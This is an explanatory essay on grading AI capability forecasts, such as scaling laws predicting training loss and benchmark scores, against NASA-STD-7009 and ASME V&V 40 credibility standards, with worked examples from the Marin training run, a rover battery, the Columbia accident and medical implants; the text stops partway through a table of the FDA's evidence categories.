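# Judging AI capability forecasts by engineering standards for model credibility: NASA-STD-7009 and ASME V&amp;V 40

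## What a capability forecast is and when engineers call a model credible

A capability forecast is a quantitative prediction of what an AI system that nobody has yet built or tested will be able to do. Developers use these forecasts to choose the size of a training run, and people who worry about dangerous abilities use them to decide when to test again. The forecasts are calculated with an equation or a computer procedure, and some engineers in older fields have written standards for deciding how far to trust such results. NASA-STD-7009, which NASA first issued in 2008 and last revised in 2024, covers the agency's models and simulations in general. V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), covers computational models of medical devices. Nobody appears to have published a factor-by-factor grading of capability forecasts under either standard, so the grades in later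 sections are a new application, and each comes with a reason.

### A forecast that somebody had to act on

In the summer of 2026 Open Athena, a non-profit that trains AI models in public, had to decide when to start the largest training run of its Marin project. It had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from 15 July and a deadline in December. The schedule allowed about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days to spare. According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the team asked itself every week whether another week of tuning the software, so that the chips did more useful work per second, would give a better model by December than launching at once. To answer that, the team had to know how much a model improves with more computation, at a scale where Marin had never trained one.

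The team launched the training run in August. The AI model has 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses 23 billion of them on any one piece of text. Open Athena said in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had publicly predicted the finished model's performance from runs 300 times smaller. A foundation donated the chips, and no second donation was lined up if the forecast proved badly wrong. Hall (2026) was still confident, writing in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting". There were some grounds for this confidence, since the project's two previous large runs had each landed within 1 percent of their target loss. But how much of an AI model's behaviour a loss describes needs some explaining.

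### Training compute, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common rule of thumb, used in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* by the AI company Magic, estimates it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, N counts only the active ones. The Marin run therefore took about 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴, operations, more than twenty times as many as either of the two runs before it.

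Loss is an AI model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text. The AI model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero, so lower is better. Loss depends on the text as well as on the AI model. Dial warns against comparing the losses of Marin's two earlier runs directly, because one of them had more computer code in its training text, and code is easier to predict. Researchers often measure loss on text kept out of training and call the result "validation loss", which is unrelated to validation in the engineering sense.

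A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI model gets right. MMLU, for instance, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Scores are closer than loss to what most people want to know, but they are coarse. If an AI model raises its probability for the right answer from 5 to 20 percent while a wrong answer remains at 40 percent, its score does not change.

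Loss, which measures how well an AI model predicts text, is easy to confuse with the share of tasks the model solves. Open Athena described its forecast as "a specific score on a standard benchmark". The benchmark was Paloma, a collection of texts on which researchers measure loss, so the public forecast did not include the share of tasks the model would solve.

### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. In the usual case, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines it, a developer estimates the loss of a costly AI model by training cheaper ones. The most familiar form is:

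L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss that the equation predicts.
- N is the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens.
- E is a floor: the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a fix how much loss comes from the AI model's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

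This example uses invented constants that make the arithmetic easy, with E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 900, and a = b = 1/3. Raising a number to the power of one third means taking its cube root.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| 8 billion | 27 billion | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.05 |

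From the top row to the bottom, training compute grows 64-fold and the loss falls by 0.35, which halves the part above the floor. If the data stay at 27 billion tokens, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 2.00, so developers use the equation to divide a budget between model size and data.

A forecast looks more accurate when its error is given as a percentage of total loss than as a percentage of the expected gain, because most of the total loss is floor. In the example, an error of 1 percent on a loss of 2.05 is about 0.02, which is nearly 6 percent of the 0.35 improvement expected from the larger run.

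To find the real constants, the developer trains several small AI models, records N, D and the loss for each, and uses a program to find the five constants that bring the curve closest to those records. The MIT EECS guide *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* recommends starting with five AI models of different sizes and also using losses recorded partway through each run. Five final losses alone would leave no data to test a curve with five unknown constants. The developer then puts the planned N and D into the fitted equation.

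The constants apply to one training recipe, meaning the design of the network, the mix of text and the training method. Hall reports that Marin's move to a new design in 2026 gave a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the old recipe. A curve with the old constants would have predicted too high a loss for the new AI model.

### Three kinds of forecast

The best-controlled kind of forecast predicts the loss of a large training run from smaller runs of the same recipe. For Marin's Delphi suite, for example, the team trained AI models on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ operations upward, fitted a scaling law to the smaller models, and registered a forecast for the largest, at 10²³ operations, before it had the result. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public page for one model in the suite, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute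 than the run itself. The team chose the network, the training text and the test, and deliberately kept the recipe fixed.

Predicting benchmark scores from loss or compute takes an extra step. The Delphi team first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability an AI model gives to the right answer, and then converts it into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' AI models. The team needs this intermediate quantity because AI models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near the level of guessing, even while their probabilities improve steadily, so their scores alone provide almost no information for fitting a curve.

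The conversion adds its own error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the S-curve on 66 tasks, using the true loss instead of a predicted one. It still missed the real scores by an average of 3.56 percentage points. Its error on families of AI models unlike those used to fit it was about four times its error on repeat runs of familiar ones. They also point out that scores averaged over many tasks follow smooth curves, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse as AI models grow. Anyone forecasting one particular ability therefore has to account for how the single task behaves.

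Other forecasts extend trends across AI models released by many developers. An outside analyst usually cannot see the recipes behind these models, but can plot their published scores against release dates or estimated compute and extend a line through them into the future. The research group Epoch AI gathers scores from its own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' announcements, and puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1. A long trend almost has to combine many benchmarks, because each one stops being useful once models score near its maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Each point on such a trend differs from its neighbours in design, data and budget, and often in who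 ran the test and how. Unlike a single-recipe forecast, the trend includes the effect of better recipes over time.

### What engineers check

Suppose an engineer must predict how far a short road bridge will sag when a lorry stops in the middle. The model's input is the load and its output is the deflection, both stock examples in the teaching slides of ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025). A textbook beam equation makes the sag proportional to the lorry's weight and to the cube of the span. For a 10-tonne lorry it gives, say, 12 millimetres.

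Verification means checking that the engineer implemented and solved the chosen equation correctly. For example, somebody might have entered the span in feet when the program required metres, or the program might square the span when it should cube it. The engineer can find such errors without visiting the bridge, by running the program on a case with a known exact answer.

Validation is checking how well the calculation represents the real bridge. The engineer parks a weighed 10-tonne lorry at mid-span and measures the sag. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation in terms of the intended use. This matters because agreement to within 2 millimetres is enough to decide whether the deck will touch a pipe below it, but not to detect a hairline crack.

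Uncertainty is the range within which the true value may lie. The engineer knows the stiffness of the steel and the weight of the lorry only approximately, and the beam equation is a simplification. The engineer might therefore report 12 millimetres, give or take 2.

Applicability is how relevant the evidence is to the situation in question. The town wants to admit 40-tonne lorries, for which the equation predicts a sag of 48 millimetres. The test with 10 tonnes supports that figure only if the bridge behaves the same way under four times the load. Past some load, steel begins to yield, and the sag then grows faster than the load. The domain of validation, NASA's term for the range of inputs over which a model has been shown to agree with measurements, stops far short of 40 tonnes here.

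A calculation can pass one of these checks and fail another. The textbook equation assumes that the ends of the beam turn freely. If the builders fix them in concrete, the bridge sags only 3 millimetres, and a program that solves the equation to ten decimal places is still wrong by a factor of four. If the ends do turn freely, an engineer who enters a span 26 percent too long and twice the true stiffness still gets the correct 12 millimetres, because the longer span doubles the calculated sag (1.26 cubed is about 2) and the higher stiffness halves it. The calculation then matches the measurement on the bridge until someone corrects one of the two mistakes.

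Scaling laws can fail in the same ways. Verification means checking that the fitting program found the constants that best match the small runs. Validation means comparing the forecast with a run that was not used in the fit. Agreement with the small runs does not count as validation, because the program adjusted the constants to produce it. NASA calls that adjustment calibration. The Delphi result counts as validation evidence by this test. The public forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run is a somewhat weaker test, because Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance and planned to keep improving the AI model during training, so a result much better than forecast would not have counted against it.

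NASA's standard also allows each output of a model to have its own domain of validation. A scaling law may predict loss very well while a benchmark-score forecast built on that law fails. Hall's remark about knowing what AI model will come out is well supported for loss, but applying it to what the AI model will be able to do requires further evidence about scores.

Engineers who call a model credible mean that its results deserve trust, and in practice they judge this for a stated decision. The ASME slides therefore include a question about what would happen if the result were inaccurate. The bridge calculation might be credible enough for placing a pipe but not nearly credible enough for admitting 40-tonne lorries.

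### "Model" and "capability"

NASA defines a model as a description or representation of a system. In a capability forecast, the model is the scaling law or trend line, and the system it represents is the neural network. But AI researchers call the network itself "the model", so "the team validated the model" could mean that the team tested a network or that it checked a forecast. Calling the equation or procedure the "forecast model" and the network the "AI model" avoids this ambiguity. Confusion is more likely now that the handbook accompanying NASA's standard (NASA, 2026) includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models, where the network itself is judged. In a capability forecast, the standard applies to the forecast model.

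"Capability" also has a different meaning in NASA's standard. Its "capability assessment" grades how developers built a model or simulation: the data they used, their verification and validation, the reviews they held and how they managed the work. Readers who come from AI may mistake this for a test of what an AI system can do. A forecasting model that correctly predicts a weak AI system could earn high grades in it. NASA grades the use of a model separately, in a "results assessment".

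## How the NASA standard grades a model

NASA's grading scheme goes back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle during launch, and while the crew was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage. Engineers had written Crater during the Apollo programme to predict pits made by micrometeoroids, and it was later adapted to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. Crater overestimated damage within its tested range, which is the safer way to be wrong, but the foam was 400 times larger than anything in that range. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues retell the episode in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, drawing on the accident investigators' report.

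Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the program overestimated the damage from small projectiles and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They judged that the foam had not gone through. The analyst had used Crater only twice before, and nobody fully presented the assumptions and their uncertainties to the mission managers. The fatal hole was in the leading edge of the wing, which the engineers had assessed mainly by judgement. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven crew members died.

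In January 2004 a team that NASA had set up to draw wider lessons from the investigation called for an agency standard on models and simulations. In 2006 NASA's Chief Engineer added that the standard must include a method for assessing the credibility of results before critical decisions. According to Blattnig and colleagues, the standard's writers found no other federal agency that had one. The NASA standard had to cover everything from airflow to radiation, so its writers specified what a team must document and what it must report to decision-makers, and left the technical methods to specialists. NASA issued the permanent version in July 2008.

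### What Revision B requires

The current version, Revision B of March 2024, contains 43 requirements. Two of them require the team to verify its model and to validate it. Nearly all the others concern what the team must record or report, such as the model's assumptions, its known defects and the qualifications of the people who ran it. A team can comply and still have a poor model. For example, it must report the uncertainty in its results, but NASA accepts a clear statement that no estimate exists. NASA (2026) warns in its handbook that compliance does not correlate with any particular grade.

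The standard is mandatory only for projects whose official directives cite it, though NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions. It covers a very broad range of models, including what NASA's handbook calls "regression models from empirical data", so scaling laws fall within its scope.

The largest change in Revision B is to the grading. Earlier versions had one credibility assessment, which a team carried out near the end of its work. Revision B splits this into a capability assessment, which a team must complete before it releases the model, and a results assessment, which it carries out for each use once the results exist. NASA made the split because some teams only build models for others, while some only run models that they did not build. Anyone who reports results to a decision maker must include both assessments.

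### Five factors for how the team built the model

Each factor has five levels, from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the best evidence NASA thinks a team could have. Readers can understand most of the capability assessment from its lowest and highest passing levels.

| Factor | Question for the assessor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Are the data behind the model good enough, and can the team trace them to their source? | The team can trace some data through informal notes | The team can trace all data to the real system, and all are accurate enough |
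| Verification | Did the team implement the model correctly? | Informal checks, with some evidence of success | Reliable checks of every part; all errors are within the project's limits |
| Validation | Do the results agree with measurements, and how close were the measured conditions to the real ones? | Sound concept (see below) | Agreement with the real system in real conditions |
| Technical review | Who reviewed the work, how formally and how recently, and how independent were they? | Colleagues gave a favourable informal review | Independent reviewers approved the work, graded the evidence themselves and reproduced the outcomes |
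| Process management | How well did the team manage its work and its versions of the model? | Informal records of roles and requirements | The team uses measurements and users' comments to improve the process and the model |

The levels between these have progressively stricter requirements. For technical review, for example, a formal review by colleagues earns level 2 and an independent review earns level 3.

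Validation is the factor that covers how a model's results compare with the real world. NASA calls the basis for this comparison the "referent". It is usually a set of measurements, but it can be results from a more detailed model if that model has itself reached the level in question.

| Level | What the evidence must show for validation |
|---|---|
| 4 | The results agree with measurements of the real system in its real operating environment. The tests cover its whole range of operation. Every output agrees. |
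| 3 | The results agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment. The tests cover a significant part of its range of operation. All important outputs agree. |
| 2 | The results agree with measurements of a representative system. The tests lie within the real system's range of operation. At least some important outputs agree. |
| 1 | The model has passed conceptual validation. The team has stated the problem clearly and understands it, and the concept and specifications are correct and adequate to the problem. |
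| 0 | The evidence is insufficient. |

Conceptual validation means checking that the ideas and assumptions behind a model are sound before comparing its outputs with data. In NASA's handbook, reviewers check before anyone builds the model whether its design reflects the real system well enough for the intended use. A model that has not passed this review cannot score above level 0 for validation, however well its outputs match the measurements. A curve that fits the data for reasons nobody understands would therefore be hard to rate above level 0.

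A model can reach level 4 even if it simplifies the real system. The handbook gives that level to a model of the power from the International Space Station's solar arrays, which uses a simplified shape for the station and mostly leaves out light reflected from nearby equipment. Its results agreed with readings and video from the station in orbit over the full range of operation. Before a system's first mission, a model of it can reach level 3 at most, because there are no measurements of the real system in its real environment. The same difficulty arises for an AI model that nobody has trained.

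### What counts as agreement

In these levels, "agree" means what NASA calls a "favorable comparison". An assessor must consider the difference between the model's average result and the average measurement, as well as the spread around each. At a minimum, the two uncertainty intervals must overlap.

An invented example shows how weak that minimum is. A team is designing a rover that must survive the lunar night, and the rover's battery will fail below −20 °C. The team has a computer model of the heat flowing in and out of the battery box. To test the model, they put the real box in a vacuum chamber at −110 °C, where sensors show the battery settling at 7 °C, give or take 1 °C.

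| Model's result (°C) | Model's interval | Sensors' interval | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ± 1 | 5 to 7 | 6 to 8 | Yes |
| 3 ± 1 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 8 | No |
| 3 ± 15 | −12 to 18 | 6 to 8 | Yes |

The results in the bottom two rows are equally far from the measurement. The last one passes only because the team gave a wider interval, and a team could pass almost any test by widening its interval far enough. A forecast that a future AI model will solve between 10 and 90 percent of a benchmark's tasks is easier to meet for the same reason.

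For this reason NASA requires each project to record its own acceptance criteria for validation and for uncertainty. The rover team might require that the averages differ by no more than 2 degrees and that the model's interval extend no more than 3 degrees either way. Only the top row then passes. NASA's handbook says the team must set these criteria at or before the start of validation, because people who have already seen the results and are short of time or money may be tempted to call them good enough. The handbook is also stricter about overlap, treating significant overlap on a graph as a first look and recommending statistical tests as more reliable. If a project requires 99 percent confidence that the error is below 1 percent, a model that looks fine on the graph may still fail.

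A model can also match a measurement because both are wrong. If a nearby heat source warms the sensor by a few degrees, a wrong model may agree with the wrong reading, and nobody has a reason to look further. The handbook calls the danger of accepting an invalid model "model user's risk" and describes such errors as potentially the most dangerous. It recommends checking the measurements as carefully as the model.

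The handbook advises teams to hold back part of the data for testing when they calibrate a model, because some models can match the points used for tuning and give poor results everywhere else. If no adjustment produces the required match, the team should suspect the form of the model and re-examine the model's assumptions.

### Six factors for how the team used it

The results assessment covers one use of the model for a particular purpose. Some of its factors resemble the development factors but apply to a later stage. For example, data pedigree covers the data used to build the model, while input pedigree covers the numbers entered to produce a particular result. In a scaling law, the losses of the small training runs are development data, and the planned size of the large run is an input.

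| Factor | Question for the assessor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | Does this use match what the model is fit for, and has anyone used it successfully in a similar way? | See below | See below |
| Input pedigree | Are the inputs good enough, and can the team trace them? | The team can trace some inputs through informal notes | The team can trace all inputs to the real system, and all are accurate enough |
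| Uncertainty characterization | What are the sources of uncertainty, and how do they affect the results? | See below | See below |
| Results robustness | How well does the team know which changes would alter the results? | An estimate by analogy with similar problems | Measured effects for most variables and for many combinations |
| Technical review | Who reviewed this use and its results, and how independent were they? | Colleagues gave a favourable informal review | Independent reviewers approved the work, graded the evidence themselves and reproduced the outcomes |
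| Process management | How well did the team manage this use of the model? | Informal records of roles and requirements | The team uses measurements and users' comments to improve the process and the results |

The name "results robustness" is slightly misleading, because this factor grades how well the team knows the model's sensitivity to its variables. A model whose answer changes greatly with a small change in one input can still earn level 4 if the team has measured that effect. By NASA's rough percentages, knowing the effects of fewer than 20 percent of the variables counts as "few" and earns level 2, while 20 to 50 percent counts as "many" and earns level 3. Level 4 requires more than half, including the most influential variables. At levels 3 and 4, the team must also have changed some variables together.

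The remaining two factors decide how far a team may stretch a model and how much it must know about its errors.

| Level | Use assessment | Uncertainty characterization |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The use lies within the domain of validation and is nearly identical to earlier uses. | The team has carried all known sources of uncertainty through to the results by a rigorous and validated method, and has analysed every output statistically. |
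| 3 | The use lies within the domain of verification and differs from earlier uses in minor ways. | The team has carried all known sources through to the results, and gives numerical uncertainties for most outputs. |
| 2 | The use lies within the model's limits and differs from earlier uses in moderate ways. | The team has identified most sources, put numbers on them and classified them correctly. It has estimated their effect on the results by a simplified method. |
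| 1 | The model suits the type of problem and the purpose, its assumptions are acceptable, and it can produce the outputs needed. The use differs substantially from earlier ones, or is the first. | The team has identified the sources of uncertainty in the inputs and described them in words, without working out their effect on the results. |
| 0 | The evidence is insufficient. | The evidence is insufficient. |

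The use assessment refers to three ranges of inputs, which normally lie one inside another. The model's limits are the widest range and enclose every input for which the program works. The domain of verification contains the inputs for which the team has shown that the program solves its equations correctly. The domain of validation is the narrowest and contains the inputs for which the results have agreed with measurements. A team that extrapolates beyond its measurements can reach level 3 if its calculations are verified there and it has done something very similar before. A first use cannot score above level 1, even in the middle of the domain of validation.

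NASA lets a team use a model outside the domains of verification and validation, but the team must put a warning, called a placard, on the results. The placard must state which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and how that may affect the results. By these definitions, the Crater analysis would have earned level 1 at best, because foam of that size was a substantial departure from anything before. The team would also have had to use a placard to warn managers about the factor of 400.

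To classify sources of uncertainty correctly, a team has to separate natural variation from ignorance. Engineers call natural variation, such as the day-to-day change in wind over a launch site, "aleatory" uncertainty, and more study won't reduce it. Doubt about whether a simplified equation is adequate is "epistemic" uncertainty. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so further work could reduce it. NASA's handbook urges caution before labeling a source aleatory. Variation is usually easier to handle in a calculation, so it is tempting to treat ignorance as variation, which can produce very misleading results.

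### Grading the rover battery

For each factor, a model gets the highest level whose conditions it fully meets. A model that meets only two of the three conditions for level 3 stays at level 2. Each project, not NASA, sets the minimum levels in advance, taking into account how much depends on the decision, and then reports the achieved levels beside them.

Suppose the rover team wants to know whether the battery needs a second heater. During the lunar night, the surroundings will cool from −50 °C to −170 °C. The model predicts a battery temperature of −12 °C, give or take 4 °C, in the coldest hour, which is safely above −20 °C. An assessor might grade five of the factors like this.

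| Factor | Required | Achieved | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 3 | 2 | The team tested the real box in a vacuum chamber, and all important outputs agreed. But the chamber reaches only −110 °C, so the tests miss the colder half of the range. |
| Technical review (development) | 2 | 4 | Independent reviewers approved the work, graded the evidence and reproduced the outcomes. |
| Use assessment | 2 | 2 | Two earlier rovers relied on the same model, but in surroundings no colder than −100 °C. |
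| Uncertainty characterization | 3 | 2 | The team ran the model 5,000 times with random values for the insulation and the heater. It knew that lunar dust could change the heat loss, and left it out. |
| Results robustness | 2 | 2 | The team varied 6 of 20 variables, including the most influential, but only one at a time. |

Three of these grades each fall short of level 3 on one point. The validation tests used the real system and got good agreement on the important outputs, but they did not cover enough of the range. The uncertainty analysis omitted one known source of uncertainty. The robustness study covered 30 percent of the variables, which is enough for level 3, but it did not test combinations of them. The assessor still has to use judgement, because NASA does not define how much of the range is "significant". Another assessor might accept half, but here the missing half contains the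 temperature that the decision depends on, which is a good reason not to accept it.

NASA tells assessors not to combine the factors or compare them with one another, because they are largely independent. An excellent review, for example, does not show how the insulation behaves at −170 °C. The team in the table is a level short on both validation and uncertainty, but averaging would hide this, because the required and achieved levels both average 2.4.

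The team could find a colder chamber and add dust to its calculation, or it could ask the managers to accept the shortfall. In either case, the team's report must show any remaining gaps and explain why the risk is acceptable. The report also needs a placard, because the prediction is for surroundings 60 degrees colder than in any test.

### Good procedure and accurate answers

An obvious objection is that the grades reward procedure rather than accuracy. Blattnig, Green and colleagues, who worked at NASA, accept this about the scale they proposed in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations* while the agency was developing the standard. Their scale has seven categories and four levels. They state that its levels rate how people did the work, not the outcome, and they expect some results with low ratings to turn out closer to later measurements than results with high ratings.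 NASA adopted a very different scale, but the objection applies to it too.

Blattnig and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that nobody can grade a model's accuracy at the time they need to rely on it. If engineers already had measurements of the real system in its real environment, they would use those instead of the model. They can, however, inspect the work behind the result beforehand. Blattnig and colleagues assume that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust, and that with a well-chosen scale, lucky results from poor work will be exceptions. This is plausible, but it is a claim about frequency, so only a long record of graded predictions and their outcomes could confirm it.

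The objection is also stronger for some factors than for others. A model must agree with measurements to reach level 2 for validation, so that factor does grade accuracy, at least at the points tested. Technical review and process management are almost entirely about procedure, and a team could follow procedure and keep thorough records while using a bad equation.

None of the use factors grades how close the answer is to the truth or how narrow its interval is. Uncertainty characterization rates how thoroughly the team worked out the interval, so a prediction of −12 °C, give or take 40 degrees, could earn level 4. Blattnig and colleagues deliberately left the size of the interval out of their own scale because the acceptable size depends on the decision, and they wanted teams to report it separately. A decision maker needs both the rating and the size of the interval. The rover's interval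 of 4 degrees either way is narrow enough to rule out a second heater, but the team calculated it without accounting for the dust and has never tested the model in such cold.

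## How the ASME standard ties evidence to risk, and whether it covers fitted curves

NASA lets each project decide how high its grades must be. ASME's V&V 40 focuses on that decision. Its developers' early slides, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, explain that other standards already covered how to verify and validate a model, and this one would help people decide "how much" of that work a particular use needs. Device makers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed V&V 40 together over several years, and ASME published it in November 2018 as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation*.

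The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. A company that simulates an implant to choose between two early sketches needs less evidence than one that wants a regulator to accept the simulation in place of a laboratory test.

### From the question to the model risk

The FDA based its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) on the standard. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented the guidance in a webinar of the same title, using the example of a metal implant that might crack under repeated loading.

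The manufacturer begins with the question of interest, the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help address. Here it is whether the implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected squeezing forces. The question has to be about the real world, not the model, and "Is the device safe?" would be too broad.

The next step is to define the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. In the example, the manufacturer combines simulations with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor, which compares the stress the implant can survive with the stress it will undergo. A statement of the context of use describes what the team models, where the main inputs come from and what other evidence the team will consider.

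The manufacturer then assesses the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and the decision leads to harm. NASA's nearest term is "criticality". Model risk has two parts:

- Model influence is how much the decision rests on the model and how much on other evidence. It is lower if the manufacturer also tests real implants, and high if the simulation is the only evidence.
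- Decision consequence is how bad the outcome is if the decision turns out wrong. For medical devices it runs from inconvenience to serious injury or death. The FDA recommends considering how likely the harm is as well as how severe.

A listener at the FDA's webinar (2024) asked whether this step judges how robust the model is. Pathmanathan answered that the decision consequence has nothing to do with the model. A cracked implant does the same harm whether a simulation or a laboratory test passed it. A manufacturer can reduce model risk by testing more real implants, because the decision then depends less on the simulation, even if the simulation itself has not improved.

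Users normally combine the two parts on a grid. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* gives an example with five levels on each axis and describes the result as semi-quantitative.

### The credibility factors

Model risk determines how thorough the evidence must be on each credibility factor. Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling*, list thirteen factors, several with sub-factors.

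| Group | Factor | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: code | Software quality assurance | How the developers test and document the software |
| | Numerical code verification | Whether the program reproduces known exact solutions |
| Verification: calculation | Discretization error | The error from dividing space and time into small steps |
| | Numerical solver error | The error from stopping an approximate calculation too early |
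| | Use error | Mistakes by the person running the program |
| Validation: model | Model form | Whether the equations and assumptions are suitable |
| | Model inputs | How sensitive the results are to the inputs, and how uncertain the inputs are |
| Validation: comparator | Test samples | How many objects the team tested, how varied they were, and how well the team measured them |
| | Test conditions | The same for the conditions of the tests |
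| Validation: assessment | Equivalency of inputs | Whether the simulation and the test had the same inputs |
| | Output comparison | How many outputs the team compared, whether they were equivalent, how rigorous the comparison was, and how well they agreed |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Whether the validation tests measured the quantity that the decision depends on |
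| | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | How close the tests were to the conditions of the actual use |

The "comparator" is what NASA calls the referent. The ASME standard lists 23 items, counting sub-factors separately. Eight concern the quality of the measurements, and only one covers how closely the results agree with them, so an engineer who reports a close match has addressed a small part of the list.

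On the other hand, the ASME standard has no counterpart to NASA's factors for technical review and process management. ASME states that the standard has no method to account for the expertise of the people who built or ran the model.

### Gradations and targets

For every factor, the user writes a gradation, a short list of activities from least to most rigorous. Pathmanathan's example for the number of test samples has three levels: (a) a single sample, (b) several samples, but too few for statistical analysis, and (c) enough samples for statistical analysis. ASME's early slides have four levels for the rigour of the output comparison: (a) comparing two graphs by eye, (b) calculating the differences, (c) calculating them and including the uncertainty on one side of the comparison, and (d) including the uncertainty on both sides.

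The user then picks a target level for each factor based on the model risk. A medium risk might justify level (b) for the number of samples. FDA staff said at the webinar that if the risk falls between two levels, the default is the higher one, though a manufacturer may argue for another.

Once the work is complete, someone must judge whether the evidence as a whole is adequate for the context of use. ASME provides no formula for this and leaves it to engineering judgement. A team that cannot reach its targets can change the context of use, for example by adding physical tests, which lowers the risk and therefore the targets.

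### One simulation with two uses

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied this process to a single simulation for two uses. The plates are titanium, and surgeons screw them across broken ribs. A standard laboratory test measures their strength by resting a plate on two rollers and pressing down on it with two more.

| | More screw holes | Plates shaped in the factory |
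|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Do extra holes weaken the plate? | Can the simulation predict how the new shapes perform? |
| Other evidence | None | Physical tests of the new shapes |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Model risk | Medium-high | Medium |

The consequence is the same in both columns because a failed plate may lead to another operation in either case. Park and Lee applied the stricter targets to both uses, since work that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. They varied only the disagreement they would accept, and allowed 10 percent in the lower-risk use.

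The simulation matched the bending tests to within 5 percent. For important outputs such as stiffness, the difference was also smaller than the combined uncertainty of the simulation and the test. The second result has the same weakness as NASA's overlapping intervals, but the percentage limit guards against it.

For the plates with more holes, the simulation predicted a change in performance of less than 0.2 percent, far smaller than the 5 percent error the tests allowed for. The prediction can still be right if the simulation has the same error for both designs, which is plausible for such similar plates. But nobody bent a plate with the extra holes, and Park and Lee acknowledge that such a test would be useful.

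Their targets also show how much freedom a user has in setting them. They aimed for at least level (b) on factors with three levels and at least level (c) on factors with four, but three of their 23 targets are lower. They chose level (a), the lowest, for both the number and the range of test conditions, which means a single condition. This was reasonable because both questions were about one standard test, but a team that wanted an easy pass could choose the same level without that justification.

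### Fixed levels and levels that the user writes

The ASME subcommittee considered a scheme closer to NASA's. Its April 2012 draft had five numbered levels, described from "unsophisticated" to "sophisticated". By February 2014 it had replaced the levels with a separate list of activities for each factor.

NASA's fixed levels let readers compare assessments. In principle, level 2 for validation means the same thing for a rover battery and a solar array. Under the ASME standard, one team's level (b) may be another team's level (a), so readers need to see each team's gradation as well as the level it assigned.

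The ASME approach is easier to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of model. Suppose an AI developer wants to grade the number of test samples behind a scaling law. A sample could be a large training run whose loss the developer predicted in advance. Level (a) would be one such run, level (b) several, and level (c) enough to estimate how often forecasts of this kind fail. NASA's levels are not this specific. The drawback of the ASME approach is that the people who want to rely on the forecast would also define the levels used to judge it.

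### What the FDA's guidance adds

The FDA reduces this danger somewhat by asking the manufacturer for a justification before it has the results. The first three of the FDA's nine steps establish the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The manufacturer then chooses what evidence to collect (step 4), sets the gradations and targets (step 5), and explains why the planned evidence would be enough (step 6). The FDA recommends sending it the plan for comments at this point. The manufacturer then does the work (step 7), judges again whether the evidence is adequate (step 8) and writes a report (step 9). If the evidence misses some of the targets, the manufacturer may still argue in step 8 that it is sufficient.

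The other addition is a wider choice of evidence. According to Pathmanathan, the ASME standard implicitly assumes that a team will validate its model with new, well-controlled laboratory tests. Such tests are often impossible, for example when a model simulates a patient's heart, so the FDA distinguishes eight categories of evidence.

| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests for bugs in the software |
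| 2. Model calibration | How well the model matches the data that the team used to tune it |
| 3. Bench test validation | Comparison with laboratory tests |
| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of a group of simulated patients with statistics from a real population |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Known behaviour that the model reproduces although nobody built it in |
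| 7. Model plausibility | Arguments that the equations, assumptions and inputs are reasonable |
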